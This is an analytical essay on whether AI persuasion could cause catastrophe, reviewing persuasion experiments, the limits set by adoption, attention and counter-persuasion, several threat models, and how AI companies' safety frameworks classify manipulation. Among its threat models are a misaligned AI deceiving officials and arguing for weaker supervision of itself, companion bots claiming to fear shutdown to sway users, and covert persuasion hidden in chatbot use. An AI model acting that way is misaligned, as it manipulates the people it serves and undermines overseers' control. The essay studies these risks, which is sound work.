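# AI persuasion and catastrophe: do the arguments survive limits of adoption, attention and counter-persuasion?

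## What is being claimed and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. At present this mostly happens in conversation with a chatbot, a program that writes fluent replies using a large language model trained on enormous amounts of text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among those who have raised the worry that such programs could become too persuasive. He wrote in October 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

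Altman was about right in one setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems changed the minds of paid participants in text conversations more than champion debaters did. But Tadepalli sees no evidence of comparable power outside the experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can now buy the technology. The American midterm elections of November 2026 appear to fit this view. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, and the Democrats won by a landslide, much as many polls had predicted. This is weak evidence either way, because we don't know what the result would have been without the advertisements.

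Analysts draw opposite lessons from the gap. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn of a potential threat to democratic societies in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Joshua Kalla, a Yale political scientist who co-wrote that warning, also worked on a 2025 paper and a November 2026 experiment that both point towards a smaller danger.

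### Terms, and three claims

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or bad ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive AI, uses the term this broadly but requires that the target be able, in principle, to resist, which rules out coercion. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Some writers don't count manipulation as persuasion. Simon, for example, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broad usage suits the experiments better, because a chatbot told to change someone's mind will probably mix honest argument with tricks, and a one-sided selection of true facts is hard to classify as either. The broad usage also leaves open whether an AI system has intentions.

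Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best humans, but writers differ greatly on how far beyond. A modest version is a chatbot that moves people several points further than an expert would in the same conversation. Elon Musk made a much stronger claim, which evidence for the modest version does not by itself support. In October 2026, in a post that Tadepalli reproduces, he wrote that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", meaning that they would succumb in a single encounter.

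Catastrophe means a lasting loss of self-government or of human control over AI, or a disaster on that scale. A lost election alone does not count.

People often conflate three claims: that AI is persuasive, that AI persuasion changes political outcomes, and that AI persuasion causes catastrophe. Experiments test the first claim directly, but they support the other two only with further premises. For example, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. They warned that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could run mass persuasion campaigns and, in extreme cases, influence elections. The experiments support the comparison with advertisements. For the warning to come true, people would also have to rely on AI for political advice, someone would have to seize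 control of the systems, and the resulting campaign would have to work on people who never signed up for a study.

Someone can doubt that AI persuasion affects elections and still think it could lead to catastrophe. Tadepalli describes a scenario in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself persuades some humans to act for it. This could happen without any change in public opinion.

### From a message to an outcome

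In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. The chance that a message persuades someone is therefore the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They criticized existing research for concentrating on acceptance, since researchers measured how a chatbot affected people who were put in front of it but left out the cost of getting people to use it.

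For a whole public and a whole campaign, two steps are too few. A rough version of the full chain looks like this:

lasting change = reach × attention × effect per exposure × durability × share left after counter-persuasion

Reach is the share of the intended audience who get the message, and attention is the share of those people who spend time on it. Together they make up exposure, which corresponds to Zaller's receiving. The people who pay attention to a message can be far fewer than those who get it. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a Democratic consulting firm told CBS News it had sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign, leading to over 35,000 conversations, or a little more than one per hundred texts. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a Cornell professor who has run some of the best-known experiments,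 calls getting people to engage with a bot in the first place a high bar.

Two constraints limit people's exposure to AI persuasion. The attention constraint is people's unwillingness to spend time on political messages. The adoption constraint is how many people already use AI systems for other purposes, what they use them for, and how far they rely on the answers. Adoption matters most for stealth persuasion, which someone hides in conversations about something else. For overt persuasion, which openly argues for a view, the attention constraint comes first.

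Most experiments measure effect per exposure, which Zaller calls acceptance. Durability is the share of the effect that remains after weeks or months. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months later, an AI effect of 12.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale had shrunk to 1.9. Counter-persuasion is anything that works against the original persuasion, such as rival campaigns, fact-checks, warnings and other AIs. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI-generated arguments for both sides of a question cancel out.

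A hypothetical campaign illustrates the effect of multiplication. A party that owns a very good chatbot wants to win over a city of one million voters, all of whom oppose it.

| Link | Invented value | Voters remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60% get a text with an invitation to chat | 600,000 |
| Attention | 2% of those hold a real conversation | 12,000 |
| Effect per exposure | 15% of those change sides | 1,800 |
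| Durability | a third are still changed on voting day | 600 |
| Counter-persuasion | the rival campaign wins half of them back | 300 |

The chatbot changes the minds of roughly one in seven people who talk to it, which would be an impressive result in any experiment, but the party gains only 300 votes in a million. If the chatbot converted everyone it talked to and the other values stayed the same, the party would gain 2,000 votes, or 0.2%. Raising attention from 2% to 40% without improving the chatbot would yield 6,000. Most sceptical arguments rest on this arithmetic, which is correct but incomplete.

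The formula goes wrong in several kinds of case, one of which is compounding. It counts a single exposure, but people may talk to the same chatbot for years. Suppose each monthly conversation adds ten points to someone's attitude, and half of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The total levels off near twenty points. It would level off below twelve if only a seventh survived, and approach a hundred, the end of the scale, if nine tenths did. So durability, a seemingly modest factor among five, can dominate the result once exposures repeat. Real attitudes will not change this simply, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to grow more persuasive as users come to trust them.

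The formula also averages over a population, which makes no sense when one person's decision is enough to cause a disaster. If an AI has a one in ten chance of talking an official into a disastrous order, the risk of disaster is one in ten, however much of the public the AI reached. The average also leaves out how close an outcome is to a threshold, since 300 votes in a million can decide a nearly tied election but not a landslide.

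Finally, the factors may depend on one another. The people who agree to chat may be the easiest to persuade. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey-takers, with transcripts from people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and judged the panel members more persuadable or more willing to engage than the typical American. If so, multiplying the effect measured in a panel by the size of the electorate overestimates the total effect. Dependence can also make the estimate too low, because an actor who owns the channel through which people get their information can increase reach and weaken counter-persuasion at the same time.

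### Experiments and control groups

Nearly all estimates of the effect per exposure come from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, assign them to receive a message or hold a conversation, and then ask for their views. Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a persuader or to a control group, which chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again, and the researchers took the difference between the groups as the effect.

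The control group matters because people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as reconsidering a question when they are asked it twice or getting tired of it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a sufficiently large difference afterwards must come from the conversation. The participants' situation was still unusual, because they had agreed to take part, had set aside the time and were being paid.

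In a field experiment, people meet the message in ordinary life and are free to ignore it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) combined both approaches in a study of 3,160 people. Some participants used a chatbot that, over eight weeks, covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The comparison is valuable because both figures come from the same study, but the conditions differ in both setting and openness, since the persuasion was covert in ordinary use and open in the assigned conversation. The figure for covert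 persuasion also reflects both how often the policy came up and how much each occasion moved people.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Using these estimates to convert survey results into real-world effects is therefore little better than guessing. The estimates also concern videos, which work differently from conversations.

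### Points, shares and votes

Researchers also report effects in different units, and headlines often confuse them. A ten-point shift on the attitude scale is a change in average agreement. Everyone might move from 45 to 55, crossing from opposition to support, or from 10 to 20, in which case nobody changes sides. The average also shifts by ten points if one person in ten swings from 0 to 100 while the rest stay put. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

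The share of people who change their view is different from the average change in attitude, and it depends on where people started and where the researcher draws the line. Chen, Kalla and Le used a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and counted any agreement as support, so a move from neutral to mild agreement counted but a move from strong to mild disagreement did not. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved average attitudes by about 14 points relative to the control group. Among participants who had at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The 48% figure sounds much larger than the 14-point shift, although both come from the same conversations.

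The two units sometimes give similar numbers, though they need not, and this makes them easier to confuse. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a report on experiments around three national elections, gives a shift of almost four points for Trump supporters in the United States and up to ten points for opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. The shares of respondents who switched their voting intention were similar, at about one in 25 and one in ten. Some researchers instead use standard deviations, which express a shift relative to how widely people's answers spread. The overt conversation that Kalla and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to the 21 percentage points.

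Relative figures also need careful reading. Simon reports that in an earlier British experiment, conversation was 41 to 52% more effective than a single written message. If conversation has an effect of around ten points, that is a gap of about three points.

All of these units describe what people say about their opinions or intentions. Rand, quoted by Vanguard, points out that voting intentions are not votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both attitudes and behaviour to test whether one predicts the other. AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated, so the chatbot that changes attitudes the most may not be the one that gets people to sign a petition or give money.

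## How AI persuasion is supposed to lead to catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe give different accounts of how AI persuasion could go from a fourteen-point shift in an experiment to something as severe as a lasting loss of self-government. Some imagine a politician persuading large numbers of voters. Others imagine ideologies holding their followers so firmly that society splits into closed groups or remains under one regime indefinitely. An AI with goals of its own might also steer the officials who ask it for advice, or the owner of a popular AI might shape what all its users believe.

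These writers rarely number their premises, so any numbered version of their arguments is partly a reconstruction. Bracketed labels mark the premises that depend on adoption, attention or counter-persuasion.

### Persuading the mass of voters

1. A politician, party or foreign government has an AI that persuades voters better than existing campaign tools do.
2. The AI reaches a large part of the electorate, and those people spend enough time with it to change their minds. *(attention; adoption, if the persuasion is hidden in everyday chatbot use)*
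3. Many of them change how they vote, or whether they vote, and the change lasts until the election.
4. Opponents do not cancel the effect with warnings, campaigns or AIs of their own. *(counter-persuasion)*
5. The changed votes decide who governs.
6. The winner makes the result permanent, for example by taking over the courts or rigging later elections.

Without premise 6, the argument shows only that the wrong side could win an election. But a ruler with a good enough AI might be able to keep winning elections without rigging them.

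In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) explain why AI persuasion might differ from ordinary campaigning. Door-knocking is expensive, needs volunteers and may not work. Ideas also tend to spread slowly because people have to persuade one another. An AI that talked personally to millions of people at once could skip this step and change mass opinion quickly, perhaps faster than political institutions could cope with. It could also pose as a crowd of supporters, and people tend to conform to what they think others believe. AI would favour whoever has the most money, personal data and technical expertise, so rivals might be unable to respond with similar campaigns, which bears on premise 4.

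In one example, someone watches a debate between two candidates and then messages a virtual romantic partner. The chatbot asks what they thought of the debate and steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. This is stealth persuasion, so its reach depends mainly on how many people have virtual partners.

Sam Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion bears mainly on premise 1, as does the philosopher Luciano Floridi's prediction about "hypersuasion", his word for the persuasive power of AI. Both predictions concern people who are already listening. According to McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?*, Floridi expects AI to become significantly more persuasive than people, partly because it can fit a message to its audience, and expects serious political and social problems to follow.

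### Ideologies that spread and hold

A different argument starts from the competition between political and religious ideologies to win and keep followers. Beth Barnes set it out in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, wrote it about a year before ChatGPT was released.

Ideologies that push hardest for converts already tend to grow, but several things hold them back. Followers pass them on imperfectly, as when children do not take up their parents' religion. Truth also gives some beliefs an advantage over others, and luck plays a part. Highly persuasive AI would weaken these brakes. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

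1. AI becomes able to win people's trust, either in a single encounter or over months as a companion or assistant. *(adoption, for companions and assistants)*
2. This happens long enough before AI can carry out long-range plans of its own for persuasion to change society.
3. Governments, movements and parents use such AI to gain followers and keep them, and people spend enough time with it. *(adoption, attention)*
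4. Ideologies that spread aggressively therefore gain on those that are closer to the truth.
5. People who fear manipulation by rival AIs shut out opposing messages, for themselves and for their children. *(counter-persuasion)*
6. Society ends up as closed groups that cannot cooperate, or as an authoritarian state that nothing can dislodge, and handles dangerous technologies badly.

Under premise 5, part of the danger comes from a defence against persuasion. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, people who worry about disinformation welcome technology that locks in their own beliefs and their children's.

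The argument does not strictly depend on companions or assistants. AI that made censorship much cheaper and ordinary propaganda somewhat more effective would also favour the ideologies whose supporters had it, and modest advantages could add up over the years.

Barnes defined "persuasive" by describing three systems. The most demanding test is for highly competent persuasion. Someone from a present-day industrialised society learns that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce realistic fake images and videos, and that it may lie or try to manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that they end up trusting it more than their other sources of information, and would keep choosing it over the next few days unless another system talked them out of it.

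The companion bot is a persona tailored to one person, who can talk to it as much as they want. After some months, there is about an even chance that they have bonded with it emotionally and want to keep talking to it. It then affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that someone else fully controls the opinions it conveys.

The assistant bot gains trust by being useful. It gives correct answers about daily life, where the user can check them, and it sounds knowledgeable and wise. There is about an even chance that the user then turns to it for answers they can't check, expecting it to be more reliable than their friends. They let it filter their information, for instance by reading its personalised news summaries, and become locked in to the product.

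Barnes estimated a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible, with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in machine learning, at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning. She gave the companion and the assistant 30% each. She called these "very made-up numbers", and they are not estimates of whether anyone would build the systems or whether the systems would cause a catastrophe.

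The year's gap corresponds to premise 2. Barnes thought that once AI can plan strategically better than people, the main danger is an AI seeking power, and manipulation is just one of the tools it might use. If Altman is right that superhuman persuasion will arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, there would be such a gap. Barnes expected one because she thought persuasion was comparatively easy to train. A conversation lasts minutes or hours, and a developer can ask people afterwards what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. She admitted that the answers would be an imperfect guide, because what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they really believe or will act on later.

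Her central claim about the present was that persuasion is limited by a shortage of personal interaction time. Canvassing seems to have little effect, while friends and partners probably influence people much more, although she noted that good data are hard to find. AI could give every voter a charismatic friend, which no campaign can do, and it could have a very large effect without being more persuasive than a human. A single conversation would not have to change anyone's mind permanently, because the effects of repeated conversations would compound if people trusted the AI and came back before the effect wore off.

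Barnes sketched how this might develop over ten years. In her pessimistic scenario, people's beliefs depend largely on the state, their parents and the groups they belong to, and ideological groups may become almost completely isolated from one another. Companies fight regulation by having companion bots tell users that the bots are afraid of being modified or shut down. In her central scenario, which is much milder, authoritarian states control their populations more effectively and democracies become more polarised, but only 1% of people have given money to an AI-promoted cult or regularly chat with an AI advancing one. Premise 6 is therefore closer to her pessimistic scenario than to her central one.

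She also raised many of the sceptics' objections herself. Evolution has probably made people hard for strangers to manipulate. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had little success, although she suspected it was not especially well run. People have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and she would have expected more to switch if brief messages could convert people. Some absurd beliefs mainly signal group membership, so they may be easy to change but have little effect on what people do. She thought that most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been mistaken, and that new ones should therefore face a higher burden of proof.

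Overall, Barnes judged the threat to be "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which developers fail to give a powerful AI the goals they intended and it seizes power. That estimate treats persuasion as a separate problem from alignment, though the two overlap. Counting another way, she suggested that a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion across a whole society, and almost all would involve some deception.

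### Steering the officials who rely on AI

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might need to persuade only a few people whose decisions matter, rather than the public.

1. Senior officials, military officers or company heads rely on an AI for advice about important decisions. *(adoption)*
2. The AI is misaligned, and nobody has discovered this.
3. Its advice moves their decisions towards its own goals.
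4. Colleagues, rival advisers and other AIs do not expose the bad advice or argue the official out of it in time. *(counter-persuasion)*
5. A small number of these decisions is enough to cause a disaster or a lasting loss of human control.

Attention is hardly a constraint here, because the official asked for the advice. Adoption matters mainly through who the users are and how far they defer to the AI, and their number is almost irrelevant. Barnes's assistant bot shows how deference might develop. An adviser that is right whenever a minister can check it may win their trust on questions that nobody can check. This argument therefore does not require superpersuasion, although superpersuasion would make premise 3 easier to satisfy.

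Premise 5 can also take a less direct form, in which the AI first argues for weaker supervision of itself, or for control over more systems, and later does something its users can no longer stop. Tadepalli describes a similar scenario, in which an AI persuades a few humans to act for it, but those humans need not hold any office.

### Controlling the AI that everyone uses

Someone who already controls a popular AI system may have no need to run a campaign. The argument for worrying about such a person or organisation goes like this:

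1. A large share of the public gets its information, advice and arguments from a few AI systems. *(adoption)*
2. A company or government can decide what those systems tell people, and uses this power to favour its own interests.
3. The users' beliefs gradually move in the direction it wants.
4. Other sources do not correct the shift, because people rarely consult them or because the same company or government controls them too. *(counter-persuasion)*
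5. The controller turns its influence over opinion into power that nobody can take away.

Limited attention is less of an obstacle than it would be for a campaign, because people come to the AI for their own reasons. It could still be an obstacle if they rarely asked about politics, since the AI's controller would then have few natural opportunities to persuade them.

McKenna finds Floridi's view too alarmist but still worries about persuasive AI. The worry is more about how many arguments AI can produce, and who gets to produce them, than about how good each one is. An organisation with enough money and technology to build a persuasive AI can spread its output cheaply on a huge scale. A few powerful actors might come to dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. McKenna compares this to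 the control a handful of technology companies already have over what people see online.

The AI could persuade people without lying. McKenna considers a favourable case, in which the AI gives people genuine reasons and evidence for conclusions its owner wants them to accept. The power would be just as concentrated if the owner used it for a good cause, such as promoting vaccination.

Burtell and Woodside make a stronger assumption about ability. If AI systems became more persuasive than, say, 99% of humans and had most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might depend heavily on the beliefs of the very small group running the systems. They also describe a version that does not need premise 2, because nobody in it has a political plan. AI that companies train for profit might push people towards whatever beliefs make them more predictable or profitable as customers.

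There is a small precedent for persuasion that nobody intended. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. Burtell and Woodside point out that Google had not intended to convince him of this. The case involves one man and one belief, so it tells us little about whole populations.

### Persuasion as part of a wider crisis

All four arguments give persuasion the leading role. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives it a supporting one. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the argument has three steps:

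1. AI causes several different harms, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, new weapons, unemployment and disinformation.
2. These harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dystopian dictatorship.

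Disinformation enters at step 1 but contributes mainly at step 2. It can give people false beliefs and make them distrust reliable sources. Either way, a society may struggle to agree on what its problems are and what to do about them, just when AI is changing it unusually fast. Other harms then go unchecked. Those harms can also make people more susceptible to disinformation. Bales suggests that this may happen to people alienated by inequality, and that disinformation may in turn make inequality harder to address.

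From there, Bales sees several ways the crisis could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power while institutions were too weak to stop them. Competing organisations might hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that refused would fall behind, until no human was really in charge. An AI might also find it easier to seize power in a society that was already failing.

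Adoption, attention and counter-persuasion all limit how much disinformation adds to the crisis, but the crisis could still happen because the other harms contribute too. Even fairly weak persuasion could matter if it made a society a little slower to notice and solve its problems at a bad moment.

Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to deserve study. The analysis focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside benefits such as AI that detects disinformation. Bales also accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

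### How AI companies class the risk

AI companies disagree about where persuasion belongs among the dangers of their products, and OpenAI has changed its position. In 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it watches for dangerous capabilities. Under that version, it tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

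OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the potential harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not go through the criteria one by one.

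The definition of severe harm looks like the main obstacle. OpenAI defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A country could lose its democracy without reaching either figure. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "research categories", a second list for risks that it thinks need more study before it can track them, such as AI that copies itself and resists shutdown.

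OpenAI still restricts persuasion by other means. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it cited its rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework as a whole divided safety experts.

The framework may soon change again. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

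Meanwhile, something close to the old category returned in a separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) covers "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Its other three categories are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. METR lists the same four in a sample framework based mainly on a draft of the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI was probably following the code.

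OpenAI defines three levels of danger for each of the other categories, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google must then review the case for the model's safety before releasing it to the public.

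Google DeepMind (2026) called this level exploratory too. The April edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as a risk domain. It adds lower warning levels, meant to catch less extreme risks earlier, for some other domains but not for manipulation.

Both companies' definitions fit the argument about mass persuasion of voters better than the other arguments. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors causing harm with released or stolen models. An AI that misled officials in pursuit of its own goals would fall under Google's separate rules on misalignment, if Google's rules cover it at all. It is also unclear whether "threat actors" could include a company that used its own AI to shape public opinion.

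## How persuasive AI is once someone is talking to it

All the arguments for alarm assume that AI can change the minds of people who are paying attention to it, though some arguments require much larger changes than others. Sceptics have reason to doubt this assumption, since most political messages have very little effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

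### Why minds should be hard to change

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020) argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that preachers, politicians and advertisers almost never persuade the masses, because people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust and what to believe.

The theory starts from evolution. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Mercier credited the basic argument to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening usually harmed listeners, natural selection would favour those who paid no attention, much as animals that live in caves can lose their sight. Some gazelles signal their fitness to wild dogs by leaping in front of them, and the dogs can rely on the signal because a sick or old gazelle can't manage the leap. A foetus has no such way to prove how much food it needs. The foetus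 and its mother both produce large amounts of hormones in a tug-of-war, and the foetus gets no more than it would have got anyway.

Humans rely on one another's messages far more than other apes do, so Mercier infers that we must be good at checking them. He calls the mechanisms we use to check them "open vigilance". They make people more open as well as more careful, because someone who can recognise a bad message risks less by listening.

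One objection is that evolution didn't prepare us for strangers with research departments, just as it didn't prepare us for junk food. Mercier accepts that people sometimes believe things they shouldn't, but he thinks they more often reject things they should believe. People who distrust vaccines, for instance, have heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it. A reviewer of Mercier's book (*Book Review*, Traditions of Conflict) accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

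It isn't clear what the theory predicts about chatbots. Mercier expects people to be stubborn when messages come from unclear sources that they can't argue with, but he thinks that in everyday conversation they mostly change their minds when they should. In laboratory experiments, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle give it up quite easily once they hear a good argument for the right one. A chatbot is a stranger, but people can argue with it and get an answer. Under the theory, then, a chatbot could persuade people when an advertisement would not, if its arguments are good.

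### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding test so far is a set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Three of the experiments concerned attitudes to ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders came from five groups, though the fifth was debaters who had returned for coaching.

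| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
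| 43 coached elite debaters | a further 8 hours or so with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the humans a fair chance. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, and everyone else had to argue for the same ones. All the human groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still led on all ten proposals. It also led comfortably in the 71% of human conversations in which the persuader relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening, so the humans had no obvious advantage in warmth.

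Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that even the best individual persuaders beat AI's average. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest, for a coached debater, was four points below that average. The method pulls extreme results towards the group average, which is sensible when each person has had only a few conversations but could hide someone who is unusually persuasive. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to beat the AI, fewer than the sixteen or so such results expected by chance alone.

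The coaching was generous too. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. In the analysis that compares the debaters before and after coaching, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 comes from a different statistical model from the 4.6 in the table.)

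Handicapping the AI did much more to close the gap. Debaters had typed about 54 words every minute and a half, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

Word for word, then, the AI argued no better than a well-prepared debater. This is some evidence against the fear that AI has a secret understanding of human weakness, but it makes little practical difference, because nobody who deploys a chatbot has to slow it down. The handicap changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

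The setting may also have favoured the AI. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. The experiments did not cover speech, and people can speak far more words per minute than they can type.

### Why more claims persuade more people

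Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's extra words mattered because they contained extra claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of the conversation, especially of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed it and how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much.

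The idea came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British participants. The researchers randomly gave the models different instructions, several based on well-known theories of persuasion. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's own views before arguing, both did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

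The pattern was even clearer in the 2026 experiments, where the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Counting only the accurate ones predicted persuasion less well than counting them all, accounting for 75% of the variation. People were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

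Participants responded to evidence, as Mercier would expect. David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 study, told AFP that this contradicts the common view that partisans ignore facts they dislike. But participants mostly failed to sort good messages from bad ones, which counts against Mercier's view that vigilance lets people do so. They had only a few minutes and little reason to look anything up, though, and they might be more careful with a claim that could cost them money.

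There is no evidence that lies persuade people better than the truth. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to be more a by-product of how many claims a chatbot makes. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand compared the problem to filling a quota, since a chatbot that needs a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones. About 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to pile on information and 78% when it was not.

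Persuaders who make many claims may also differ in other ways, so none of this proves that the claims cause the persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by forbidding some chatbots from using facts and evidence. The chatbots argued for rival candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. When the chatbots could use facts, people assigned to opposing chatbots ended up about ten points apart in both countries. When they couldn't, the gap was about four points in Canada and two in Poland.

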